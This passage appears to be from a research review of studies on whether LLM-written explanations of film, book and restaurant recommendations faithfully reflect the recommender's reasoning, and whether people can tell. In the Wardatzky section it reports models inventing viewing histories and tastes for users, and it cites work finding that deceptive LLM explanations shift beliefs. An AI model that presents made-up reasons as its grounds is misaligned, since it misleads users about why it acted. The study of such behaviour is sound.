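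Silva therefore added a third score, Weighted Coverage. GPT-4o ranks the preferences by how much importance the explanation gives them. The score is the Shapley value of the first preference, plus half the value of the second and a third of the value of the third. If GPT-4o ranked *Heat* first, *Amélie* second and *Alien* third, the score would be 0.17 + 0.08 + 0.22 = 0.47. An explanation that put *Alien* first would score 0.81. Silva treated scores below 0.5 as failures.

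### What the models cited and what had mattered

In one case, Mixtral recommended *The Godfather* to someone who liked *Terminator 2*, *Charlie's Angels* and *Thelma & Louise*. Its explanation cited the first two and included the point that *The Godfather* is not a horror film, unlike the three films the person disliked. But the two liked films it cited had negative values, meaning they had made the recommendation less likely. The explanation left out *Thelma & Louise*, which had the highest value (0.45). Precision was 0.6 and recall 0.75 because the disliked films had mattered, but Weighted Coverage was −0.18.

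The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines its average precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The first figure in each cell is for items to choose and the second for items to avoid.

| Model | Films | Songs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.37 | 0.23 / 0.38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.36 / 0.43 |
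| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.35 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but Mixtral scored higher on books to read, contrary to the dissertation's statement that GPT-4o did best on every task. For books, all four models explained what to avoid better than what to read, although the text describes explanations of what to avoid as consistently worse.

Books had the lowest scores. When GPT-4o recommended a book, only 28% of the preferences it cited had been important to the recommendation, compared with 72% for films. For every model, at least three quarters of the book explanations scored below 0.5 on Weighted Coverage. Silva suggests that the models have less knowledge of books. Another possibility is that they recommended the same few popular books to many readers. If a model would recommend a book whatever the reader's preferences, every preference has a Shapley value of zero,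 and an explanation that cites any of them is unfaithful.

Some faithful explanations cannot reach the 0.5 threshold, which Silva set after looking at the data. If a model recommends a film only when it sees all six preferences, each preference has a value of 0.17, and the highest possible Weighted Coverage is 0.31. A random ranking of six preferences whose values add up to 1 gets the same score on average, a baseline that the dissertation does not report. The measure is also strict because each model chose only two items, so a film that slipped from second place to third counted as no longer recommended.

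Silva acknowledges that a high score also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The test checks which preferences an explanation cites, but not its claims about them. An explanation could correctly name *Alien* as the main influence and then invent a plot for *Blade Runner*, or credit a film's humour when the model had responded to its genre.

All five models in the two studies are from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that wrote the texts participants rated. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how faithful current models are, though researchers could test those models the same way. Nobody rated the explanations whose faithfulness Silva tested, so the two studies cannot show whether people prefer explanations that cite the preferences behind a recommendation.

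## When the recommender's real reasoning is known: faithful against familiar explanations

In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of recommendations from a film recommender simple enough for the researchers to know why it gave each film a high score. Some explanations were based on the recommender's actual calculation, and others on films the participants already liked. Participants rated the explanations based on films they liked slightly higher for transparency, although the recommender did not work the way those explanations implied.

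### A recommender whose calculation people can read

Manderlier and colleagues used a version of matrix factorization that restricts the learned numbers so that, unlike the usual ones, they have a plain meaning. It approximates a table of ratings, X, as the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ WH

X and W both have a row for each film. X has a column for each user, while W has a column for each of a few "user types", and each entry in W is the rating from 1 to 5 that a user of that type would give the film. H holds each user's mix of types, as nonnegative shares that add up to 1. A user's predicted rating for a film is the average of the types' ratings, weighted by that user's shares.

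Suppose there are three types, and a hypothetical user is 60% the first, 30% the second and 10% the third.

| User type | Her share | Type's rating of film A | Share × rating | Type's rating of film B | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted rating | | | 4.1 | | 4.1 |

Both films get 4.1, but for different reasons. Film A scores well because the type she most resembles loves it, and film B because all three types like it. A faithful explanation would tell her the reason for each film's score.

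The system uses her past ratings to estimate her shares, but it never compares a new film with the films she has rated. An explanation that says she will like film A because it resembles one of her favourites therefore describes a comparison the system did not make, even though her rating of that favourite helped determine her shares.

The real system had five types of viewer, which it learned from ratings of 100 popular films by 135,616 people, including 440 students and staff at a French-speaking university in Belgium, who rated ten films each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a language model with downloadable weights, was then given each type's ratings, along with the films' titles and genres, and wrote a description of the type. It named one type the "Thought Provoker", who likes dark psychological films such as *Parasite* and *Fight Club*, and another the "Dark Explorer", who likes *Joker*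 and *Pulp Fiction*. These sound much alike, although the model was told to make the descriptions distinct. The recommender had only ratings and no data about themes, so "dark" is the language model's interpretation.

The recommendations also depended partly on chance. To vary them, the software drew three films at random from up to 20 with a predicted rating of at least 4. Each film's chance of being drawn was proportional to its predicted rating, so a film predicted at 4.8 was only about 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as one predicted at 4.0. None of the prompts for explanations mentioned this step.

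### What the four groups saw and how they rated it

The researchers divided the 440 people evenly into four groups, and 326 finished the study, about 80 per group. Each of the 326 judged three recommended films, for 978 judgments in total. One group saw the recommendation and a synopsis but no explanation. The other three groups also saw explanations in French, written by the same language model and at most two sentences long.

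| Explanation | Information in the prompt | Example, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | The user types and the user's mix of them | *Forrest Gump* combines an epic, emotional story with historical moments, deep characters and surprising twists |
| History-based | Films the user had rated highly, with their genres | *The Martian*, like *Guardians of the Galaxy* or *Interstellar*, blends space adventure with a moving story |
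| Combined | Both | *Django Unchained* mixes action and drama like *Saving Private Ryan*, and recalls *The Silence of the Lambs* |

Everybody rated the films, and the three groups with explanations also rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale.

| What participants rated | p-value across groups | Significant differences between kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the film | 0.64 | none |
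| Helps me understand why the system recommended this film | 0.041 | history-based above model-based (p = 0.037) |
| Helps me understand broadly how the system works | 0.027 | history-based above model-based (p = 0.044) |
| Lets me make an informed decision about whether I will like it | 0.001 | model-based (p = 0.008) and history-based (p = 0.004) above combined |
| Helps me determine whether I would like it | 0.008 | history-based above combined (p = 0.006) |
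| Makes me more likely to watch it | 0.21 | none |
| Makes me trust the system more | 0.078 | none |
| Overall satisfaction with the explanation | 0.001 | model-based (p = 0.001) and history-based (p = 0.018) above combined |

All the statistically significant differences were negligible or small by Cliff's delta, which is how often a rating from one group is higher than a rating from the other, minus how often it is lower. The median answer was 4 out of 5 for every question in every group.

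The two transparency results are also statistically fragile. The paper says that random assignment makes the ratings independent, but each person gave three, and someone who rates generously will probably do so all three times. The paper does not mention averaging each person's ratings before testing, and if the researchers did not do this, the p-values are too low. The pairwise tests also seem to correct for the three comparisons within each question, but not for testing seven questions. With p-values of 0.037 and 0.044, the two results could easily lose significance under a stricter analysis. The finding of lower satisfaction with combined texts is more secure.

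Explanations did not change people's opinions of the films. Manderlier and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts do not bias people. But the study used 100 popular films, including *Jurassic Park* and *Iron Man*, so many participants had probably already seen the recommended film, and two sentences were unlikely to change their opinion of it. The researchers also suggest that explanations may make people more willing to watch, because participants tended to agree with that statement. However, the group without explanations did not rate the statement, so there is no comparison for this result.

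In written comments, several readers of model-based texts said the explanation interested them more than the synopsis did. Many others called the wording vague, generic or too emotional, and some said it could apply to any film or any user. Readers of history-based texts liked seeing films they knew but complained of repeated phrases, shallow reasons and irrelevant titles. The same titles kept appearing because each person had rated only ten films. Some comparisons were poor. For example, one text described *Iron Man* as having a complex character and deeper themes, "much like" *Gone Girl*, a thriller about a missing wife. Several readers of the combined texts could not see how the films were related, which may be why those texts scored lower.

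### Why the faithful texts were vague

The prompt for model-based texts explained the factorization and then told the language model to write "without mentioning matrix factorization or user type weightings". It also told the model to describe broad trends and not to link the recommendation to a single type. Film A in the example above scores high only because one user type loves it, and the prompt kept the model from giving that reason. The model was left to describe the film's appeal, and such a description is hard to tell apart from an advertisement.

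A model-based text that revealed the method could have read, "You rate films much like a group of viewers who love war epics, and that group would give this film 5 out of 5." This would still be easy to read. The experiment did not include such a text. It compared texts that mentioned familiar films with texts that did not, so it cannot show that people prefer familiar explanations to faithful ones. The history-based texts in the study by Feng and colleagues had a similar advantage over generic ones on the score that included transparency.

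Calling the model-based texts faithful is also generous. The language model received the right information, but nobody checked whether each text matched the user's shares. The sentence about *Forrest Gump* doesn't mention the user, so a reader could not check it against the shares. It is faithful mainly in that it makes no false claim about the cause of the recommendation.

On the second transparency question, people who read history-based texts agreed more that they understood broadly how the system works. From those texts, a reader could reasonably guess that the system looks for films similar to their favourites, but that is wrong here. If the difference is real, an explanation can increase people's sense of understanding by giving them a mistaken idea. The favourites were real, though, unlike in some of the conditions that Wardatzky and colleagues tested, where the language model had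 no true information about the user.

The participants all came from one university, so they were more educated than the general public. Manderlier and colleagues argue that this matters little because nearly everyone watches films. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair for these participants, but people with less education might react differently to abstract descriptions of taste.

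### Restaurant explanations built from the model's own weights

A larger experiment had the opposite result. In *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026) based explanations of restaurant recommendations on the numbers inside the recommender, and people rated these explanations above every alternative. *Information Systems Research* published the final version as *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention*.

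Their recommender predicts ratings on Yelp, a website for reviewing local businesses. It connects each restaurant to "neighbours", such as places nearby, places in the same category and places that the same people visit. When it builds its numerical profile of a restaurant, it gives each neighbour a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights depend on a score:

score of a neighbour = a · (features of the restaurant) + b · (features of the neighbour)

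Here *a* and *b* are lists with one coefficient for each feature, such as bike parking or a full bar. If the coefficient for bike parking in *b* is positive, a neighbour with bike parking gets more weight. Anyone with access to the model can therefore see which neighbours influenced a restaurant's profile and which features made them influential.

To write an explanation, the software finds the recommended restaurant's most heavily weighted neighbours among those the user has rated highly. It then selects the features that contributed most to the weights and gives only these restaurants and features to the language model. The model must list the evidence it used, and the software rejects any draft that cites anything else. The language model then scores the remaining drafts, and the software keeps the best one.

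Leng and colleagues checked whether this reduced errors. In an audit based on 102 restaurants, three people looked for statements that the information in the prompt did not support. When GPT-4o received the features of several restaurants in an ordinary prompt, 24.24% of its explanations contained such a statement. A typical mistake was to credit the recommended restaurant with another one's outdoor seating. With the restricted procedure, the rate was 9.8%. The software checked the evidence list, but a language model can list the right evidence and still attach a feature to the wrong restaurant.

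An explanation that uses the model's real weights is still not completely faithful. The weights help form the restaurant's profile, but the explanation leaves out the user's profile and further layers of calculation, which also affect the predicted rating. Leng and colleagues confirm in the published article's online appendix that the prompts contain nothing from the user's side of the model. The ranking of features also ignores whether a feature raised or lowered a neighbour's weight, so the text could present a feature that lowered the weight as a point in common. Leng and colleagues call the weights evidence that people can inspect and do not claim that they are causes.

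Making the weights readable also reduced accuracy. In the working paper, the readable version had a typical error of 1.21 stars on restaurants in Ontario, compared with 1.13 for a version with extra layers that obscure each feature's role.

### The experiment with 1,363 people

Leng and colleagues recruited 1,900 people online and kept 1,363 after removing those who failed attention checks. Participants answered on behalf of their closest friend. They first said what kind of food and service the friend likes, which determined which of six restaurants the page would recommend. They then imagined that the friend had visited two similar restaurants and rated both 4 out of 5. Everyone saw a page that looked like Yelp, with one of five versions of the recommendation:

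- no explanation (324 people);
- a "relevant business" text, which said that the restaurant resembled the two the friend liked (288);
- a social text, which said that the friend's own friends favoured such places (266);
- a SHAP text, based on the three features with the highest Shapley values in a separate rating model (233);
- the grounded text, based on the recommender's own weights (252).

GPT-4o wrote all the explanations, which were 60 to 68 words long, and participants rated them on a seven-point scale. The table below shows the average ratings. Its last column gives the grounded text's lead over the SHAP text in standard deviations, calculated from the averages and spreads in the appendix. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

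| Measure | None | Relevant business | Social | SHAP | Grounded | Lead over SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched the friend's interests | 4.77 | 5.47 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 5.82 | 0.65 |
| Friend would try more recommendations | 4.31 | 5.02 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 5.24 | 0.30 |
| Transparency | – | 4.89 | 5.03 | 5.64 | 5.83 | 0.15, not significant |
| Trust | – | 4.73 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 5.35 | 0.40 |
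| Persuasiveness | – | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.55 | 5.23 | 0.43 |
| Satisfaction | – | 4.79 | 4.77 | 4.94 | 5.42 | 0.32 |
| Effectiveness | – | 4.80 | 4.84 | 5.33 | 5.49 | 0.11, not significant |
| Efficiency | – | 4.79 | 4.87 | 5.33 | 5.48 | 0.11, not significant |

The grounded text had the highest average on every measure. Compared with no explanation, it raised the match with the friend's interests by 0.75 standard deviations and interest in further recommendations by 0.70. Its lead over the simple "relevant business" text was much smaller on these measures, at 0.29 and 0.17. The 0.17 difference is borderline significant, since one appendix table marks it as significant at the 5% level, while a regression in another gives p = 0.062.

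The published summary calls SHAP the strongest of the other explanations. This holds for transparency, effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but SHAP scored lowest of the four kinds of text on persuasiveness and both measures of interest. The grounded text scored clearly higher than SHAP on trust and persuasiveness, but its lead was not significant on whether people understood the basis of the recommendation or could make better decisions.

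The attention checks removed more people from some groups than others. If the 1,900 were split evenly, the checks removed about 15% of the group without an explanation, 34% of the grounded group and 39% of the SHAP group. The people who remained did not differ significantly between groups in age, gender, race or experience with Yelp, but they may have differed in patience or attentiveness. This casts most doubt on the comparisons with the group that saw no explanation, which also showed the largest effects.

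### Did grounding cause the higher ratings?

Participants could not see where an explanation came from, so they would have given the same sentence the same rating if a language model had guessed it without the weights. Grounding an explanation in the weights can raise its rating only by changing what the text says, and here it made the text very familiar.

The appendix prints the full wording for one of the six restaurants, Fanzone Wings & Ribs. Before the recommendation, participants read that the friend's two earlier restaurants offered chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, and suited both lunch and dinner. The grounded text then said the same of Fanzone and urged the reader to try it. The SHAP text named the two earlier restaurants and mentioned the casual atmosphere, but it added free WiFi and options for children, which were not in the introduction. It also praised a lively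 bar, which fit what participants had said, because this version of the page was for friends who like a full bar. The grounded text still matched the introduction more closely, which made it easy to conclude that Fanzone suited the friend's interests.

The grounded texts had another advantage, because only they were chosen from several drafts. The software scored each draft on the six qualities in the lower part of the table and weighted those scores using an earlier pilot study of what made people respond to recommendations. In the pilot's regression for interest in further recommendations, which pooled all kinds of explanation, only trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction had significant coefficients. Those are the same three qualities on which the grounded text later beat SHAP. This may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the selection had worked, whatever evidence the drafts used.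 Leng and colleagues say their experiment compares whole strategies and does not isolate any one component.

The grounded explanations in the Leng study got better ratings, but the experiment does not show that grounding was the reason. The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, because in both of them readers gave better ratings to the text that pointed to things they already knew. In the Manderlier study, this was the history-based text, and the prompt had removed the recommender's evidence from the faithful text. In the Leng study, it was the grounded text, because the prompt required the language model to cite the recommender's evidence.

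A faithful explanation can also be familiar if the recommender works with things customers already know. Leng and colleagues' system uses restaurants and amenities, so customers can understand its evidence without translation. A mix of five abstract user types has to be translated, and the translation can lose what made the mix informative. A company that wants explanations to be both faithful and familiar could choose a recommender that compares items directly.

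The setting may also have helped the grounded texts. Manderlier and colleagues' participants read about their own favourite films and could object when a comparison felt forced. Leng and colleagues' participants knew their friend's tastes, but the history of restaurant visits was made up, so they had less basis for disputing a text's claims about it.

Leng and colleagues propose a better experiment that would vary the evidence in an explanation separately from its wording. Such a study should also measure how faithful each text is, for example by removing a cited restaurant from the user's history and checking whether the recommendation changes. Neither study did this. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025), which proposes a method for finding the interactions that influenced a recommendation, observes that most research measures qualities such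 as persuasiveness, clarity and satisfaction rather than faithfulness.

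## Explanations that could not be true were rated highest: the Wardatzky study

The history-based explanations in the Manderlier study misrepresented how the system worked, but they did mention films that participants had rated. Some of the explanations tested by Wardatzky and colleagues lacked even that factual basis, because the language model knew which film it had to explain but nothing about the user's tastes or how the recommender had chosen the film. The 216 participants rated these explanations highest. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude in their summary that people do not "reliably detect non-factual content", but the experiment did not test whether people can detect it, and participants probably lacked the information to do so.

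### What the language model knew

The recommender, PGPR, learned by trial and error which links to follow through the knowledge graph in MindReader, a public dataset about films. It outputs the path it took, such as from *Interstellar* through "Drama Film" to *Dark Water*. The researchers picked 100 users at random and took the top ten recommendations for each. They dropped 11 because they could not match the films to a catalogue of synopses, which left 989.

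An OpenAI model with downloadable weights, gpt-oss 120b, then explained every recommendation 18 times, each time from a different prompt. The prompt had optional blocks for the viewing history, the details of the recommender and its path, the reader's expertise and the aim of transparency, which could be combined in 24 ways. The researchers used 17 of these combinations and added a baseline prompt with only the title and the path. Six of the 18 prompts contained neither the history nor the path.

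Two of the researchers read ten explanations per prompt, 180 in all, to see what information the model had used, and they agreed in every case. When a prompt contained both the path and the history, the model used the film on the path and ignored the rest of the history. When a prompt contained neither, the model made up claims about which films the user had watched or which genre she liked. Two other language models, Cogito and Gemma, did the same as gpt-oss.

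These explanations count as hallucinated because no evidence supports what they claim about the user. Wardatzky and colleagues write that they "cannot be factually correct", which is slightly too strong. A model given only the title *Dark Water* may guess that the user likes dramas, and for many users it will be right. The guess is also better than a random one, because the recommender picked the film for its links to things the user had watched. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of facts that language models make up about users, separates unsupported claims from false ones by giving its checker both the facts the user had revealed and the user's actual attributes. Wardatzky and colleagues did not count how many of their model's guesses were right.

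### Five kinds of text and their ratings

Showing people all 18 kinds of explanation would have cost too much, so the researchers chose five and took 20 texts of each. They recruited 234 people through Prolific, requiring at least a high school degree because the texts were hard to read, and excluded 18 who failed attention checks. The other 216 each read eight texts of one kind, and each kind had 42 to 45 readers. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 5, covering satisfaction, transparency, understanding of why the film was recommended, persuasiveness, scrutability and the quality of the recommendation.

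| What the prompt contained besides the film's title | What the model knew of the user's tastes | Average of all six ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A lay reader, the aim of transparency | nothing | 3.63 |
| A lay reader, the viewing history, the aim of transparency | up to 20 films | 3.57 |
| A lay reader, the viewing history | up to 20 films | 3.49 |
| The viewing history | up to 20 films | 3.49 |
| The recommender's path | the film on the path | 3.12 |

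The differences across the five kinds were highly significant for every statement, but the paper reports no tests of which kinds differ from each other. The path text is clearly behind the rest, and the researchers call the differences among the other four small. As a rough estimate, if participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, which would be normal on a five-point scale, the difference between two groups of 43 people would have a standard error of about 0.14. The ungrounded text's lead of 0.13 over the history-only text would then be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce, while its lead of 0.51 over the path text would be more than three.

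The prompt for the history-only text also lacked two instructions that the ungrounded text's prompt contained, to write for a lay reader and to aim for transparency. The fairest comparison is between the ungrounded text and the text in the second row, whose prompt differed only in containing the history. The ungrounded text leads by 0.06 points. Giving the model the user's viewing history therefore did not measurably improve ratings. This is a more cautious conclusion than saying that people prefer invented reasons, but it is still worrying for anyone who relies on ratings to choose an explanation.

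Even this comparison is imperfect, because the different kinds of text mostly explained different recommendations. Language models had also rated the texts, and the researchers chose 15 of the 20 texts of each kind by how much those models disagreed about them. Only the other five came from a group in which all five kinds of text explained the same recommendations, and the paper gives no separate averages for that group.

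Wardatzky and colleagues included the ungrounded texts because earlier research suggested that explanations by language models can persuade people even when they are not factual. They cite Maes and colleagues, whose main evidence comes from research outside recommendation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The film texts were not especially persuasive, since persuasiveness had the lowest average of the six statements, at 3.13 across all five kinds of text, barely above the middle of the scale.

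### Participants thought the texts would help them spot mistakes

Scrutability had the highest average, at 3.78, meaning participants tended to agree that the explanations would help them identify wrong recommendations. This average includes the people who read ungrounded texts.

An ungrounded text can give little help of this kind. Its prompt contained the title and some fixed sentences, so the model would write much the same thing for someone who would love the film as for someone who would hate it. A reader might still spot a bad recommendation if the text describes the film accurately or attributes to her a taste she knows she doesn't have, but she cannot tell from it whether the recommender had a good reason.

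Participants' answers on scrutability were closely correlated with their answers on the other statements. Participants who liked a text and wanted to watch the film usually also said that the text would help them notice errors, which suggests that the scrutability question partly measured general approval. Little earlier research is available for comparison. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that none of the user studies it analysed had focused on scrutability.

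### Why the text based on the path came last

Of the five texts, only the path text contained the recommender's actual route to the film, and it was also far shorter than the others. Across all 989 recommendations, it averaged 28 lemmas (words counted in their dictionary form) in a single sentence. The researchers asked for as much detail as possible within one paragraph in every prompt, but the path prompt contained very little for the model to write about. The longest texts, from a prompt that the researchers did not test on people, averaged 150 lemmas in about four sentences.

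Longer texts got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46 between word count and average rating over the 100 texts that people read. Texts that were harder to read were also rated higher, with a correlation of −0.31 between reading ease and rating. The 2020 review describes an earlier study that also found long and strongly confident explanations more persuasive.

These correlations don't prove that length caused the low ratings of the path text. Twenty of the 100 texts were path texts, which were short and unpopular, so they would produce some correlation between length and rating even if readers disliked them for another reason. Calculating the correlation within each kind of text would help to separate the effect of length from other differences between the kinds, but the paper does not report this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises the same problem about explanations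 of AI systems in general. When researchers compare methods that differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, they cannot attribute the results to correctness alone.

Readers may also have judged the path text correctly. A hypothetical sentence based on the path above is "We recommend *Dark Water* because you watched *Interstellar*, and both are drama films." It is true and faithful, but thousands of films are dramas, and these two have little else in common. A person who gives it 2 out of 5 for satisfaction is correctly judging that the reason is poor, and her rating doesn't show that she failed to recognise it as true.

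A fairer experiment would keep length and style constant. It could compare a 100-word text that used the path and added a synopsis of the film with a text of the same length that cited an invented favourite. Feng and colleagues did keep length constant, but they did not compare true texts with false ones. Because the Wardatzky study did not control length and style, it shows only that people prefer a detailed paragraph to a bare sentence, even when nothing supports the paragraph's claims about the user.

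### A high rating does not mean that readers were fooled

None of the six statements was about whether the text was true, and the researchers did not ask anybody to sort true texts from false ones. A participant could therefore doubt that an explanation was accurate and still rate it highly because it was clear, friendly and informative about the film.

An average can also hide a minority who noticed. If a fifth of the readers realized an explanation was invented and gave it 2, while the rest gave it 4, the average would be 3.6, almost exactly what the ungrounded text received. Participants could explain their ratings in an optional comment box, and some may have written that a claim looked made up, but the paper does not report the comments.

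Such a mixture is possible because participants disagreed widely. Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. Here α ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 and was highest for the ungrounded texts. With this much disagreement and about 17 people rating each text, the averages for single texts are rough. The disagreement does not bias the comparison between the five kinds, but an average of 3.63 describes few individual readers well.

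Research on "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information, shows that ratings can depend very little on content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a system that recommended healthy choices, in which real and placebic explanations raised people's trust in the system by the same amount. People can probably tell an empty sentence from an informative one, but many of them were likely content to get any reason at all. The same may be true of the film explanations, but the Wardatzky study had no group without an explanation, so we cannot tell from it how much the mere presence of a text contributed to the ratings.

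### What participants could have checked

Participants judged explanations written for somebody else, so they would have needed to know what that person had watched to notice that a favourite film was made up.

Participants probably saw three films from the user's history, though the paper does not spell this out. It does print the instructions for the language models that rated the texts. These described a Friday evening, listed three films that "you" had recently watched, with a synopsis of each, and then gave the recommended film and its explanation. The paper says the user study had a similar design and used synopses in its instructions.

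Seeing three films from the user's history would not have been enough to tell whether an explanation was made up. The instructions presented them as some of the films the user had watched, so an explanation that cited a fourth film did not contradict the information shown. True explanations would often have looked just as unsupported, because the model chose its examples from a history of up to 20 films. If it cited two of 20 films, and the researchers drew the three on display independently, the chance that neither cited film was on display is 17/20 × 16/19, or about 72%. A reader who distrusted every explanation that mentioned a film not on display would therefore have rejected most of the true ones.

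Participants could question an invented taste a little more easily. If the three films were all romantic comedies and the text praised the user's love of horror, a participant might have become suspicious. But the model inferred its invented tastes from the recommended film, which the recommender had picked for its links to the user's history, so those tastes would often have fitted that history.

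Participants were also asked whether the recommendation "fits my taste". Some may have answered for the imaginary viewer and others for themselves. A participant who likes atmospheric thrillers would find nothing wrong with being told that she does, even if the real user never watched one. Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge that people might spot false information more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. Their results support only the claim that outsiders who see little of a user's history do not penalise made-up reasons. They do not establish whether the users themselves would notice, and a rating scale is the wrong way to find out.

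### How to measure whether people can tell

In a direct test, researchers show people a mixture of grounded and hallucinated explanations and ask them to flag the ones they think are made up. The researchers must know in advance which explanations are which. They can then calculate the hit rate, H, which is the percentage of hallucinated explanations that people flag, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the percentage of grounded explanations that people flag.

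The hit rate is meaningless alone, since a person who flags everything catches every hallucination. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that people flag true and false texts equally often, as they would by guessing. A d′ of 1 indicates moderate skill, and a negative d′ means that people flag true texts more often than false ones.

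If participants flagged 30% of hallucinated explanations and 25% of grounded ones, d′ would be z(0.30) − z(0.25) = −0.52 − (−0.67), or about 0.15. This predicts that the same people, shown one explanation of each kind side by side, would correctly pick the hallucinated one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Reporting only the 30% would make them look better at detecting hallucinations than they are.

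*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this method to study whether people could tell an AI from a human in conversation. It also avoids infinite values of z, which occur at rates of 0% and 100%, by adding 0.5 to the number of flagged cases and 1 to the total. A group that flags none of four texts therefore gets a rate of 0.5/5, or 10%, instead of zero.

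Participants can also rate how confident they are that each text is true, instead of answering yes or no. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) used such ratings for answers from language models and calculated a statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a d′ of 0.15 corresponds to about 0.54. The ratings in the Wardatzky study can't be used this way because they measure satisfaction with a text rather than confidence that it is true.

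### Failing to find a difference is not finding equality

A non-significant difference is not enough to show that people cannot tell when an explanation is made up, because a small experiment will usually find no significant difference whether or not they can.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that "Humans cannot reliably detect hallucinations," but its data are too imprecise to support this. In the study, 29 people read explanations of how simulated rescue workers behaved and marked any information they thought was false. The researchers estimated that the odds of a participant marking an error were 1.62 times as high when there was one, which was not a significant difference. The standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval for that ratio from about 0.26 to 10, so the data are compatible both with people being much worse than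 chance at detecting errors and with people being very good at it.

An equivalence test is the right tool for such a claim. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference above the margin and one to rule out a true difference below the margin's negative. They can call the results equivalent only if both tests succeed. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative margin and the positive one.

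Many results establish neither a difference nor equivalence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised advice from an AI, the AI's likeability was 0.24 standard deviations lower when the advice was personalised to the user's context. After correction for multiple tests, this difference was not significant (p = 0.47), but the equivalence test was not significant either (p = 0.10), so the experiment leaves open whether personalisation affects likeability.

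In the case above, with 30% and 25% flagged, let the margin be ten percentage points and assume that the judgments are independent.

| Texts of each kind | Difference in flagging | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | −5 to 15 points | neither a clear difference nor equivalence |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 2 to 8 points | a real difference, but smaller than the margin |

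With 1,000 judgments of each kind of text, the researchers could conclude that people notice some difference, but not enough to protect them. A hundred of each would not support any conclusion. The larger test would take about 100 people reading 20 texts each. It would need somewhat more judgments in practice, because those from the same person are not fully independent.

The ratings in the Wardatzky study could not pass such a test. With the standard error of 0.14 assumed earlier, the 90% interval for the 0.06-point effect of leaving out the history would run from about −0.17 to 0.29, which is too wide to rule out a 0.2-point difference in favour of the ungrounded text. Even passing would show only that people like the two kinds of text equally.

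### A direct test with 164 people

At least one study has asked people to report errors in recommendation explanations. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) presents a recommender that writes paths through a knowledge graph one step at a time, as a language model writes words. An earlier system of this type, PLM, often wrote links that the graph did not contain. On film data, only 6% of its three-step paths had no such errors. The researchers wanted to know whether users would care about these errors.

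The researchers recruited 164 people through Prolific and gave each a made-up viewing profile. Participants read explanations of film recommendations in several styles. The relevant ones had the form "because it shares" an actor or other feature with a film "that you previously enjoyed". The researchers wrote accurate content by hand for half of these, and PLM supplied the content for the other half, which contained errors. A template turned each path into a sentence, unlike the fluent paragraphs that gpt-oss writes.

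The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned one that explanations might contain mistakes. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Inaccurate texts flagged (hits) | Accurate texts flagged (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 33.3% | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Warned | 13.3% | 22.0% | −0.34 |

People who were not warned could partly tell inaccurate texts from accurate ones. They missed two thirds of the inaccurate texts, but flagged them three times as often as the accurate ones. With a d′ of 0.81, they would be expected to pick the inaccurate text out of a pair about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Balloccu and colleagues average the two hit rates to 23.3% and stress how hard it is to detect errors, but this overlooks how rarely people flagged accurate texts.

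The warned group's result is stranger, because a warning normally makes people flag more of everything, which should raise both rates. Instead, false alarms doubled while hits fell by more than half. If each group had about 82 people and the percentages refer to people, the 9-point gap between the warned group's two rates is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so these participants may have been guessing. Under the same assumptions, the difference between the two groups is too large to dismiss as chance, and the paper's only explanation for it is greater scepticism.

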